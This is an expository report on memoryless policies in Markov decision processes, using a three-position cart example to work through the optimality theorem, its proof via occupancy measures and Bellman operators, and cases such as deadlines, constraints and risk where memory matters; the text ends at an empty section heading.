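# Memoryless policies and goal pursuit in Markov environments

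## Policies, states and what an agent can remember

A memoryless policy is a rule for choosing actions based only on the present situation. An agent that follows one behaves the same way whenever it meets the same situation, regardless of what happened before. The idea comes from the theory of Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in an environment whose response is partly random. Operations researchers use these models for stock control and queues. The models also underlie reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards.

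A person halfway through an errand has to remember what the errand was and which parts of it are done. Whether an artificial agent also needs memory to pursue a goal depends on the definitions of "state", "memory" and "goal", which are all fairly exact in the theory.

### The model

The agent makes the choices, and the environment is everything else that affects the outcome. At each time step, the agent sees the state of the environment and takes an action. It then receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment moves to a new state. Lecture notes from the University of Alberta define a Markov decision process (MDP) as five items, (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the reward for that action. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that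 makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

The word "Markov" refers to a condition on the transition probabilities:

P(Sₜ₊₁ = s′ | S₀, A₀, S₁, A₁, …, Sₜ, Aₜ) = P(s′ | Sₜ, Aₜ)

Anyone who knows the current state and action gains nothing, for predicting the next state, from also knowing what came before.

The Markov property is a demand on what goes into the state. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, define the state as all the relevant information available at the moment of decision. By "relevant" they mean that the state and the chosen action together must determine the rewards and the probabilities of what comes next. A modeller who has left something out can restore the Markov property by adding it to the state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that this always works, because in the extreme case the state can contain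 the entire past. So the claim that an agent can do well using only the current state is more interesting when that state is smaller.

### A cart on a short track

A small example, adapted from the load-unload problem in *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999), makes the definitions easier to check. In that problem, a cart must drive from an unloading place to a loading place and back. The smallest version in the paper had three locations, each trial ended when the cart got back, and the agent could not see whether the cart was carrying anything. The version here also has three locations, but the cart goes on delivering forever and, for now, the agent sees the load. *Learning from Scarce Experience* also uses repeated delivery, with trials that last 100 steps and a best policy that shuttles the cart between the two ends.

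The track has an unloading end U, a middle M and a loading end L, and the agent can move the cart left (towards U) or right (towards L). The cart fills when it reaches L. If it reaches U with a load, it empties and the agent earns 1. Every other move earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Pushing the cart against either end of the track leaves it where it is. A 2001 program file by Doug Aberdeen, which appears in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021), has the same rule for the ends of the track but rewards loading as well as unloading.

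The cart has three positions and two load conditions, which make six combinations. Two never occur when the agent chooses an action, because by then a cart at L is full and a cart at U is empty. The MDP therefore has four states and fits in a small table.

| State | Result of moving left | Result of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| U, empty | stays at U, empty; reward 0 | M, empty; reward 0 |
| M, empty | U, empty; reward 0 | L, loaded; reward 0 |
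| L, loaded | M, loaded; reward 0 | stays at L, loaded; reward 0 |
| M, loaded | U, empty; reward 1 | L, loaded; reward 0 |

This example involves no chance, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. The agent earns rewards by repeating a cycle of four moves (right, right, left, left), with a reward on the fourth.

The table also shows why position alone cannot serve as the state. Moving left from M earns 1 if the cart is full and nothing if it is empty, so someone who knew only that the cart was at M could not predict the reward.

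### Discounting and value

The return is the sum of all the rewards from some moment on, with each further step of delay multiplying a reward by γ:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The value of a state under a policy is the expected return for an agent that starts in that state and follows that policy. For a cart that starts empty at U and runs the four-move cycle, rewards arrive on the fourth move, the eighth and so on, and the value is

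γ³ + γ⁷ + γ¹¹ + … = γ³ / (1 − γ⁴) = 0.729 / 0.3439 ≈ 2.12

Each move closer to delivery divides this value by 0.9, which gives 2.36 at M empty, 2.62 at L and 2.91 at M loaded. As a check, the value at M loaded should equal the reward of 1 plus 0.9 times the value of being back at U, and 1 + 0.9 × 2.12 is 2.91. A policy that picks left or right with equal probability at every step also makes deliveries, but rarely, and its value from U is about 0.57.

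Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps an infinite sum finite, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. Puterman and Chan also give a less obvious interpretation, that discounted value equals the expected undiscounted total in a process that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ. Under this interpretation, the cart has a one-in-ten chance of shutting down after each move and makes ten moves on average.

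The discount factor therefore sets the planning horizon, which is how far ahead consequences count. The University of Alberta notes derive a bound for this: if no single reward exceeds 1, everything after the first H steps can add at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) to the return. With γ = 0.9, the bound drops below 0.01 once H reaches 66. An agent with γ = 0 tries to maximize only the next reward, so left and right are equally good in every state of the cart except M loaded. The planning horizon is independent of how much an agent remembers, so an agent with no memory can still look 66 steps ahead.

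Discounting is partly a convenience. The Alberta notes say that it may not reflect the real objective of a decision problem, and mention alternatives such as the average reward per step, which is a quarter for the four-move cycle.

### How much of the past a policy reads

The history at time t is the sequence of states and actions up to the present decision, (S₀, A₀, S₁, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, Sₜ). If the agent perceives only part of each state, its history consists of observations and actions instead. In the most general sense, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the available actions for every possible history. Puterman and Chan classify policies by the information they use and by how they pick the action. A deterministic policy specifies one action, while a randomized policy draws an action from a set of probabilities. A policy can be of either kind whatever information it uses, so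 each row of the next table has a deterministic and a randomized form. The last column counts the entries that a deterministic policy of each class would need, written out in full, to cover 20 moves from U.

| Policy class | What it reads | A rule of this class for the cart | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-dependent | the whole history | at U go right, at L go left, at M repeat the last move | 1,048,575 |
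| Dependent on state and time | the current state and the step number | right, right, left, left, by the clock | 80 |
| Memoryless | the current state | right when empty, left when loaded | 4 |

The first count is so large because every move doubles the number of possible histories. Puterman and Chan note that this exponential growth generally makes history-dependent policies impossible to store over long runs. The cart has only 2⁴ = 16 deterministic memoryless policies, however, which is few enough to check by hand.

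When the cart starts empty at U, the three rules in the table produce the same sequence of moves, but their moves can differ when it starts in other states. If the cart starts at L with a load, the clock rule spends its first two moves pushing against the end of the track and gets a value of 2.12, compared with 2.62 for the memoryless rule. The rule that repeats the last move needs a default if the cart starts at M, because there is no last move to repeat. The memoryless rule uses the least information and is also the most robust of the three. That result is specific to these rules, since a better history-dependent rule could copy the memoryless one and ignore the rest of the history.

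A memoryless policy is a special case of a policy that depends on state and time, one that uses the same rule at every step. A policy that depends on state and time is itself a special case of a history-dependent policy, one that ignores most of the history. Access to more of the past can therefore never lower the best value an agent could achieve.

The literature uses these names inconsistently. Puterman and Chan call a policy "Markovian" even if it changes from step to step, and add "stationary" when it does not. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, applies "markovian" to policies that depend only on the last visited state, so that two histories ending in the same state always lead to the same choice. *The Fundamental Theorem*, a later lecture in the Alberta course, calls such policies "memoryless", the term used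 in this report. Peshkin and colleagues also call policies "reactive" when the agent can use only its latest observation.

The "Markov" in "Markov decision process" describes the environment and doesn't restrict the agent's policy. A history-dependent policy can make the sequence of states depend on the distant past, even though each transition depends only on the current state and action.

### What a memoryless agent keeps

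A memoryless policy depends only on what the agent currently sees, but the agent does not start from nothing at each step. Murphy separates three things that change as an agent runs: the state of the world, the agent's internal state, and the parameters of its policy, which a learning algorithm may adjust on a slower time scale. Memory in the ordinary sense is part of the internal state, which can hold anything from a summary of past observations to a complete log. A memoryless agent has no internal state beyond what it currently sees, but it does have parameters. For the cart, these are the four entries of a table, and for a neural network they are the weights, which may number in the billions.

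Those parameters can hold a lot of information about the past. Whoever wrote the cart's table had already worked out that going right from U, away from the only place that gives a reward, leads to a reward three moves later. The cart can follow the table without having to repeat this reasoning at every step or store a record of it. Similarly, a trained network can use the results of its training without repeating the training or storing a record of it.

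The policy has to be fixed for the word "memoryless" to mean much. If a learning algorithm keeps changing the weights during the run, the weights carry information about the past, and the agent can act differently on two visits to the same state because of what happened in between.

An agent's goal can persist in its policy or in its input. No entry in the cart's table mentions deliveries, but the goal is implicit because the entries are the ones that a person who wanted deliveries would choose. Cifuentes works with goal-conditioned policies, which take a description of the goal along with the history, so the same agent acts differently when given a different goal. A goal-conditioned policy can also be memoryless if the goal description is available at every step.

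### What counts as pursuing a goal

Goal pursuit here means choosing actions over many steps to maximize a fixed objective. For the cart, the objective is the discounted sum of delivery rewards. "Many steps" matters because an agent that always took the largest immediate reward would have no reason to leave U. The definition deliberately omits memory, since including it would settle by definition whether an agent can pursue a goal without memory.

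Equating goals with rewards in this way is an old assumption. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) tries to establish whether this is true. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that the hypothesis leaves out some goals. A reward function puts every outcome on one scale, so it cannot express the view that two outcomes are not comparable, or that no amount of one good makes up for the loss of another. The objection seems right for such goals, so results about reward-maximizing agents do not necessarily apply to every goal a person might have.

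*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses a looser definition, scoring a policy by how well one can predict its actions by assuming that it optimizes a given utility function with some degree of competence. Clumsy agents therefore count as partly goal-directed, and an agent that reliably does the worst thing possible can score as high as one that does the best. Defining goal pursuit as maximization is more useful here because the loss from forgetting is then the best value achievable with the full history minus the best value achievable without it.

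That difference is zero for the cart when its load is visible. It is also zero in every MDP with finitely many states and actions, because some memoryless policy does as well as any other policy. But this result assumes that the agent sees the whole state and that its objective is a discounted sum of rewards, each of which depends only on the current state and action. Many agents meet neither condition. When does an agent do worse by forgetting the past?

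## Why the current state is enough: the theorem and its proof

It helps to begin with the case in which forgetting costs nothing. Take any MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, and write V(s, π) for the value of state s under policy π. Then there is a deterministic memoryless policy π* such that

V(s, π*) ≥ V(s, π) for every state s and every policy π

"Every policy" includes policies that depend on the whole history or the time step, and policies that choose actions at random. The same π* is best from every starting state, so the agent doesn't need to remember where it started.

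*Markov Decision Problems*, a textbook chapter on these models, gives a short argument for why the current state should be enough. Suppose two histories end in the same state, but a policy acts differently after each. From that state on, rewards and transitions depend only on the state and the agent's actions, so each continuation has the same value after both histories. The agent can therefore use the better continuation (if they tie, either one) in both cases without lowering the policy's value. Repeating this for every such pair of histories removes the policy's dependence on the past. But there are infinitely many histories, so the theorem needs a more careful proof.

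In a 1964 paper (abstract reprinted in Celebratio Mathematica), David Blackwell reduced the question of whether the current state is enough to a single decision. Someone observes x and y, then picks an action whose payoff depends only on y and the action. Blackwell found that there is no point in letting the choice depend on x if x and y come from a known probability distribution. In a sequential problem, y is the current state and x is everything that came before.

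### Who proved what

The idea that the current state is enough is older than its proof. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) objected to the classical method of listing every possible sequence of decisions and comparing the returns, because it required too much information. He thought a rule that gives the decision at any stage in terms of the current state was sufficient, and he supported this mostly by appealing to common sense. In *A Markovian Decision Process*, Bellman (1957) then studied an undiscounted problem with N steps, which came from the replacement of worn equipment. If every transition probability stays above some fixed positive number, the best total return grows in proportion to N, and there is a steady-state policy for long runs. This result is closely related to the discounted theorem but is not the same.

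Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) credits Ronald Howard's 1960 book with the theorem for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. Later authors tend to credit Blackwell. *Markov Decision Problems* attributes the theorem to his 1965 paper on discounted dynamic programming, while Feinberg, in *Total Reward Criteria*, credits Blackwell and the Russian probabilist Nicolai Krylov with the existence of optimal memoryless policies in finite MDPs. Feinberg and Shwartz, introducing the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, note that many experts regard Lloyd Shapley's earlier work on stochastic games as the first study of MDPs, since an MDP is a stochastic game with one player.

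Textbooks on reinforcement learning often define the optimal value as the best that memoryless policies can achieve, which skips the question of whether history-dependent policies can do better. Derman and Strauch (1966) addressed this question in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes* by showing how to replace a history-dependent policy with a memoryless one.

### Replacing a policy that remembers

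The version of this argument in *The Fundamental Theorem* uses the discounted occupancy measure, which counts how often a policy takes each action in each state:

ν(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a)

A visit at time t counts as γᵗ, so early visits weigh more than late ones. All the entries together add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for the cart. The value of a policy is then

Σₛ,ₐ r(s, a) ν(s, a)

Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same value, whatever the rewards are. For the cart, only the state and action pair "M loaded, left" gives a reward, so the value of any policy is its occupancy of that pair.

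Now take any policy π, however much it remembers, and any distribution μ over starting states. Write ν(s) for the sum of ν(s, a) over the actions. The memoryless replacement is

π′(a | s) = ν(s, a) / ν(s)

In each state, the replacement policy π′ chooses each action with probability equal to that action's share of the old policy's discounted visits to the state. In states that the old policy never visits, π′ can choose any action.

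*The Fundamental Theorem* leaves the proof that π′ has the same occupancy measure mostly to the reader, but it is short. A visit to a state s′ either happens at time 0 or comes one step after a visit to some state s, and the extra step costs a factor of γ. So

ν(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ ν(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

The Markov property does its work here. The probability of moving from s to s′ is the same whatever history led to s, so the old policy's memory has no separate term in the equation. Substituting ν(s) π′(a | s) for ν(s, a) gives

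ν(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ ν(s) Σₐ π′(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

The state occupancies of π′ satisfy this equation too, by the same reasoning. The equation has only one solution. If there were two, the sum over states of their absolute differences would be at most γ times itself, so it must be zero because γ is below 1. So π and π′ visit each state equally often in the discounted sense. Multiplying their shared state occupancies by π′(a | s) shows that they also take each action equally often in each state.

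As an example, suppose the cart follows the usual four-move cycle except at U, where it alternates. On its first, third and fifth visits to U, it pushes left against the end of the track and wastes a move. On its second, fourth and sixth visits, it goes right. This policy has to remember whether it pushed last time. Starting from U, it repeats a cycle of five moves:

| State and action | Moves on which it occurs | Occupancy ν |
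|---|---|---|
| U, left | 1st, 6th, 11th, … | 2.44 |
| U, right | 2nd, 7th, 12th, … | 2.20 |
| M empty, right | 3rd, 8th, 13th, … | 1.98 |
| L, left | 4th, 9th, 14th, … | 1.78 |
| M loaded, left | 5th, 10th, 15th, … | 1.60 |

The value from U is the last entry, 1.60. The memoryless replacement goes left at U with probability 2.44/(2.44 + 2.20), or about 0.526, and right with probability 0.474. The odds are not even because the wasted push always comes before the useful move, and earlier moves count for more. With p as the probability of going left, the value of the replacement from U is

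(1 − p)γ³ / (1 − pγ − (1 − p)γ⁴)

which also comes to 1.60.

The two policies still behave differently. The alternating cart always makes its first delivery on the fifth move. The randomized cart makes it on the fourth move 47% of the time, on the fifth 25% of the time, and later otherwise. Only the discounted averages match, which is enough when the objective is expected reward but may not be enough for other goals.

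### Why the replacement depends on the start

In general, the replacement depends on where the agent starts. The alternating cart has the same replacement from every starting state only because its wasted push always comes exactly one move before the useful one. The clock rule from the previous section, which moves right, right, left, left regardless of position, has different replacements for different starting states. If it starts at U, it never goes right from L, so its replacement always goes left there. If it starts at L, it wastes its first two moves pushing right, and its replacement has to go right from L with probability 0.45.

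No single memoryless policy can exactly match the clock rule's value of 2.12 from both ends. A memoryless policy can match it from U only by running the four-move cycle without waste, and then it does better than 2.12 from L. The replacement argument alone doesn't guarantee such an improvement, because it gives a memoryless policy for each starting state, and these policies could differ.

Derman and Strauch's replacement policy instead gives each action the probability that the old policy would take it at time t, given the state at time t and the starting state. Mansour (1999), in *Markovian Policy*, proves the same result in a few lines by induction. If both policies have the same probabilities over states and actions at one step, they have the same state probabilities at the next, and the rule then makes the action probabilities agree as well. The new policy therefore matches the old one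 at every step, without discounting. Derman and Strauch call such rules "memoryless", but in the terms used here they depend on both state and time, because the rule can change from one step to the next. Applied to the alternating cart at U, their method would give a deterministic schedule of five moves. The occupancy measure removes the dependence on time by averaging over it.

Occupancy measures are also useful for computation. The equation that links ν to μ and P is linear, and so is the formula for value, so the best occupancy measure can be found by linear programming. *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* used linear programming to find optimal rules for several problems of this kind. *The Fundamental Theorem* has a two-state example in which value is a nonlinear function of the probability of staying in the first state but a linear function of the occupancy measure. The agent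 earns 1 each time it stays in the first state and 1/2 on any other move, and once it leaves it can't return. With γ = 0.9, the value is 5.45 if the agent stays with probability 0.5, 7.37 if it stays with probability 0.9, and 10 if it always stays.

### One policy for every starting state

To find a policy that is best from all states at once, the proof turns from counting visits to looking one step ahead. Suppose v assigns a number to each state, as a guess at its value. The Bellman operator T turns this guess into a new one:

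(Tv)(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

The new number for s is the best the agent could get by taking one action and then receiving a final reward of v(s′) in the state s′ where it lands.

T brings any two guesses closer together. If u and v differ by at most d in every state, their averages over next states also differ by at most d. Multiplying by γ shrinks this to γd, and taking the maximum over actions can't make it larger. So Tu and Tv differ by at most γd, which makes T a contraction. By a standard theorem of Stefan Banach, a contraction on the space of such guesses has exactly one fixed point. Call it V*. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

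V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

Now let π* be a policy that is greedy with respect to V*, meaning that in each state it picks an action that achieves this maximum. It is memoryless because the maximum depends only on the state, and it is deterministic if it breaks ties in a fixed way. Suppose an agent starts in s, follows π* for k steps, and then receives V* of the state it has reached as a final reward. Its expected discounted return is exactly V*(s), because each step satisfies the Bellman equation with equality. The final reward contributes at most γᵏ times the largest absolute value of V*, which goes to zero as k grows. So the value of π* is V*(s) for every s.

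For any other policy, the Bellman equation gives an inequality at each step:

r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ E[V*(Sₜ₊₁)] ≤ V*(sₜ)

We multiply this by γᵗ, take expectations and sum over t. The V* terms cancel in pairs except for the first, so the expected return is at most V*(s₀). This proves that π* is the best memoryless policy. If a history-dependent policy starts in state s, its replacement π′ for that start has the same value at s, and π* does at least as well. Different starts may need different replacements, but π* is at least as good as all of them, which completes the proof.

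The inequality holds after every history, so the replacement step isn't necessary. *Markov Decision Problems* omits it and applies the cancelling sum directly to all policies. The occupancy argument proves a stronger result, which also covers policies that are not optimal. It shows that for every policy with memory, some memoryless policy performs equally well from the same fixed start.

One policy can be best from every state, which *The Fundamental Theorem* calls somewhat surprising. Doing well from U does not require doing worse from L, and an exercise in *Markov Decision Problems* shows why. Given any two deterministic memoryless policies, a policy that is greedy with respect to the larger of their two values at each state does at least as well as both from every state.

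### Checking the cart

The previous section worked out the values of the four-move cycle but did not show that the cycle is optimal. The Bellman equation lets us check this by testing just one deviation in each state. In the table, the agent makes the wrong move once and then goes back to the usual rule.

| State | Usual move | Value | Value after one wrong move | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U, empty | right | 2.12 | 0.9 × 2.12 = 1.91 | 0.21 |
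| M, empty | right | 2.36 | 0.9 × 2.12 = 1.91 | 0.45 |
| L, loaded | left | 2.62 | 0.9 × 2.62 = 2.36 | 0.26 |
| M, loaded | left | 2.91 | 0.9 × 2.62 = 2.36 | 0.55 |

Every deviation gives a lower value, so the four values satisfy the Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution, so these are the optimal values. The four comparisons therefore rule out the other 15 deterministic memoryless policies and every history-dependent policy.

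Value iteration finds the answer from scratch by applying T repeatedly, starting from a guess of zero for every state. After one round, M loaded has the value 1 and the rest are still 0. L reaches 0.9 in the second round and M empty reaches 0.81 in the third. A policy that is greedy with respect to these third-round values already makes the right move in all four states, although U is still at 0 and its true value is 2.12. The general error bound in *The Fundamental Theorem* guarantees that every value is within 0.01 of its true value after 66 rounds. This equals the planning horizon found earlier for γ = 0.9, since k rounds of T amount to looking k steps ahead.

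### Replanning from the current state

Bellman based his approach on what he called the principle of optimality. Whatever the first decision of an optimal policy is, and whatever state it leads to, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the problem that starts in that new state. If something better were possible from the new state, the agent could switch to it and improve the whole plan.

This means that an agent without memory can plan again at every step. Starting from U, the best plan for the cart begins right, right, left, left. Suppose that after two moves, with the cart loaded at L, the agent loses its plan and any record of how the cart got there. If it plans again from L, it gets left, left, right, right, and so on, which is the rest of the old plan. The values also agree, since discounting the 2.62 at L by two steps gives 0.81 × 2.62 = 2.12, the value at U. The agent can replan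 without the old plan as long as it has the state, a model of the environment and the same objective as before.

One reading of the principle can fail in states that the plan never reaches. *An Informal Look at the Principle of Optimality* gives a counterexample in which a policy takes a foolish action in a state that it reaches with probability zero. A plan for the cart could include a similar instruction to stay at U forever if the cart is still there after the first move. The plan is still optimal from U, because the first move takes the cart right and the instruction never applies. But if some accident kept the cart at U, the rest of the plan would be worthless. The paper recommends relying on the optimality equations instead, and an agent that solves the Bellman equation again at each step would avoid this mistake.

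With discounting, ties between equally good plans do no harm, even if an agent that replans starts on one plan and then switches to the other. *Markov Decision Problems* sets as an exercise the result that a policy is optimal from a given start exactly when, after every history that can occur, it takes only actions that achieve the maximum in the Bellman equation. The agent can therefore break ties differently each time.

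Without discounting, switching can fail. Suppose that a single delivery ends the cart's run and earns 1, and that delay does not reduce the reward. Waiting for one move is then as good as making progress, because a delivery worth 1 is still available afterwards. An agent that always breaks the tie in favour of waiting never delivers. Hordijk (1975) states in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, a study of undiscounted problems, that a policy is optimal if and only if it is "conserving", meaning that each action preserves the best achievable value, and "equalizing", meaning that the expected value still to be collected goes to zero. The waiting agent meets only the first condition. When rewards have a fixed bound, a discount factor below 1 keeps the sums finite and also ensures the second condition.

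### Average reward

The theorem also holds for the long-run average reward per step, as long as the MDP is finite. In every finite MDP, some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Such a policy is often called Blackwell optimal. As γ approaches 1, the discounted value of a memoryless policy multiplied by (1 − γ) approaches its average reward. For any policy, the long-run average reward (or its lower limit, if the average keeps fluctuating) can't exceed the lower limit of (1 − γ) times its discounted value. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore also maximizes average reward. The cart's four-move rule is optimal for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. Its discounted value multiplied by (1 − γ) is (1 − γ)γ³/(1 − γ⁴), which rises from 0.21 at γ = 0.9 to 0.246 at γ = 0.99 and approaches 0.25, or one delivery every four moves.

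Another route to the same conclusion starts from a 1964 result by Cyrus Derman. According to *A property of sequential control processes* (Strauch and Veinott, 1966), an agent that cares only about the long-run frequencies of states and actions needs only to draw one deterministic memoryless policy at random at the start and keep to it. If the aim is to maximize a single average, even the random draw is unnecessary, because its result is an average over the policies that might be drawn, and the best of them does at least as well. The draw can matter when the agent must also keep another average within a limit, which was one of the cases that interested Derman and Strauch.

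### Infinitely many states or actions

*Markov Decision Problems* includes an exercise that extends the discounted theorem to countably many states, provided that each state has finitely many actions and the rewards are bounded. With infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. If the actions are the numbers 1, 2, 3, … and action a earns 1 − 1/a, every action is worse than the next, and no policy is optimal. Feinberg notes that in discounted problems with countably many states, for any chosen margin, some memoryless policy still comes within that margin of the best possible value.

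Without discounting, memory can be essential. Consider an environment with one state, in which the agent must pay a toll at every step, may choose any toll of the form 1/a, and wants to minimize the total. A memoryless policy has the same positive expected toll at every step, so its expected total is infinite. An agent with a clock can pay 1/200, then 1/400, then 1/800, and so on, for a total of 1/100. It could make the total as small as it liked by starting with a lower toll, but could never reach zero, so no optimal policy exists. With discounting, the agent no longer needs a clock to keep the total this low. If γ = 0.9, paying 1/1000 at every step also gives a discounted total of 1/100.

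The toll problem belongs to the class that Feinberg calls negative, in which no reward is above zero. He points out that in this class the best memoryless policies can do much worse than the best policies overall. For total-reward problems, he showed in earlier work that, from a given starting state, policies that depend only on the state and the time are as good as general ones, so a policy only needs to track the time in addition to the current state.

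In several kinds of problem, the infinite set can prevent any policy from being optimal, but if an optimal policy exists, some memoryless policy is optimal too. Hordijk proved this for undiscounted problems with countably many states, provided the expected total of the absolute rewards is finite under every policy. Blackwell had earlier proved it for problems without negative rewards, and Orkin (1974), in *On Stationary Policies*, extended that result to more general state spaces, with a memoryless policy that is optimal from almost every starting state.

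Good memoryless policies are harder to guarantee for average reward. Yu (2021), in *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies*, notes that with countably many states there may be no memoryless policy that is optimal or even close to optimal. But Faĭnberg (1978), in *The existence of a stationary ε-optimal policy for a finite Markov chain*, proved that near-optimal memoryless policies exist if the number of states is finite, the action sets are compact (closed and bounded sets of numbers, for example), the transition probabilities vary continuously with the action, and the rewards are upper semicontinuous. The last condition rules out a reward that rises towards a level as the action approaches some value, then drops at that value.

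### A good memoryless policy may be hard to find

The theorem guarantees that a good memoryless policy exists, but not that we can find it. Comparing all the deterministic candidates is impractical for large problems, because with A actions in each of S states there are Aˢ of them. Dynamic programming is much faster, since its running time is polynomial in S, A and 1/(1 − γ). But S can be enormous. An environment described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ states, too many for even one round of value iteration. Adding past events to the state to restore the Markov property increases S further.

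The theorem also does not imply that any particular memoryless policy is better than any particular policy with memory. Always moving left is a memoryless policy, and it earns nothing when the cart starts from U. The rule that repeats the cart's last move at M needs memory, but from U it does as well as the best memoryless policy. It also doesn't need to observe the load, which the best memoryless policy does.

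## Goals that depend on more than the current state

Suppose the cart's agent must deliver one load and then stay at U. The agent sees only the cart's position and load, so an empty cart at U looks the same before and after the delivery. A deterministic memoryless policy has only one action for that state. If the action is "right", the cart sets off again after delivering its load, and if it is "left", the cart never leaves U.

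Randomizing doesn't help much. A policy that leaves U with a fixed probability p above zero will eventually leave again after the delivery, so it has no chance of delivering once and then staying forever. An agent that uses one bit of memory to record whether it has delivered always succeeds. Over a run of ten moves, a cart that goes straight to L and back whenever it leaves does best with p = 1/7, which gives it a probability of (6/7)⁶, or about 40%, of making exactly one trip.

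The theorem doesn't cover this goal, because success depends on past events as well as the current state and action. This is no longer a problem if a bin at U is visibly full after the first delivery, because "U, bin empty" and "U, bin full" are different states, and a memoryless policy can go right in one and left in the other.

### Deadlines

An agent with a deadline needs to know how much time is left. Suppose the cart runs for exactly ten moves without discounting, each delivery adds 1 to the total reward, and each change of position subtracts 0.1. A round trip from U is worth 0.6, but only if at least four moves remain. The cart does best by making two trips and then waiting at U, for a total of 1.2. Under the best deterministic memoryless policy, it sets off a third time, reaches only L, and ends with 1.0.

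*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that if a task has a time limit and the agent can't observe the time, the run seems to the agent to end at random. This can happen in any state, with a probability that depends on the agent's own behaviour. The paper recommends including the remaining time in the state. Elapsed time would also work if the limit never changed.

Discounting avoids this problem. It works like a constant chance of stopping after each move, so the expected time left is always the same and the agent doesn't benefit from tracking time.

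### Limits on a second cost

An agent can often satisfy a constraint on a second quantity without keeping a record of how much it has used. In *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2019) consider discounted problems with several rewards or costs and a fixed distribution over starting states. The memoryless replacement from the previous section works here too, because its occupancy measure determines the expected total of every reward and cost. The replacement may need to randomize.

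In the cart example, the expected discounted number of departures from U is 2.91 when the agent starts there and runs the four-move cycle. Suppose the limit is half of that, 1.45. Deterministic memoryless policies that make deliveries exceed the limit, and the others earn nothing. A memoryless policy that leaves U with probability 0.225 at each opportunity, and otherwise follows the usual rule, meets the limit exactly and has a value of 1.06. No policy within the limit can do better, even with memory, because each delivery comes at least three moves after its departure, so the value is at most γ³ × 1.45 = 1.06. The agent could get the same expected totals by tossing a fair coin once and then either running the cycle forever or staying at U forever, but it would have to remember the result of the toss.

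Feinberg and Piunovskiy note that in finite MDPs, the achievable combinations of totals are exactly the weighted averages of the combinations that deterministic memoryless policies achieve. Their main theorem covers "atomless" problems, in which no single state ever has positive probability. The environment in these problems is random enough that deterministic memoryless policies can achieve any combination that other policies can.

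This reasoning covers limits on expected totals, not limits on each run. If the cart may leave U at most three times in any one run, its agent has to know how many departures it has left. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate blur this distinction when they suggest that, to maximize the smaller of two expected totals, the best choice may depend on how much of each reward the agent already has. That is true of the totals in a single run, but not of expected totals. If one action earns the first reward and another earns the second, choosing between them with a fair coin at every step is as good as any policy with memory. Their theorem doesn't depend on this point and still holds. A single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies by several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards.

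### Risk

An agent that cares about risk may need to know how much reward it has already collected. In a simple example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the two random outcomes are equally likely and lead to the same state. An agent that always chooses 1 averages a total of 1.5, with a variance of 0.25. An agent that remembers the first reward and chooses the opposite always gets a total of 1, with no variance. If the objective is the mean minus four times the variance, the first agent scores 0.5 and the second scores 1.

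Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a common measure of risk, and averages the return over the worst fraction τ of outcomes, such as the worst 10%. To maximize it, an agent can pick a target b, minimize the expected shortfall of its return G below b, and then choose the target for which

b − (1/τ) E[max(b − G, 0)]

is largest. For a given target, the right action can depend on the past. Suppose the target is 2 and one decision remains, between a certain reward of 1 and a 60% chance of 2. An agent that already has 1 should take the certain reward and reach the target. An agent that has nothing should gamble, since its expected shortfall is then 0.8 and not 1. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) uses the part of the target still to be earned as an extra state variable. Together with the ordinary state, it summarizes the history well enough for a deterministic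 policy to be optimal.

With discounting, the record of past reward needs rescaling. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call it the stock and credit the idea to a 2011 paper by Bäuerle and Ott. The stock c changes after each reward r according to

c′ = (c + r) / γ

Dividing by γ expresses past rewards in units of present ones, so the agent needn't also track the time. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that a risk measure applies to the distribution of returns as seen from the start of a run, and the stock lets an agent partway through the run work out how its next action affects that distribution.

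Ávila Pires and colleagues found conditions under which a policy that depends only on the state and stock is optimal. Many objectives besides CVaR meet these conditions. They also trained a single agent to aim for different final scores in the video game Pong, using the starting stock to set the target.

The stock can take infinitely many values. If a cart starts with no stock and runs the usual cycle, its stock is 1.11 after the first delivery, 2.80 after the second and 5.39 after the third, and it keeps growing. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that learning with the stock is difficult in practice because the training signal is sparse, and that researchers often use workarounds such as capping rewards.

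### Sequences of events

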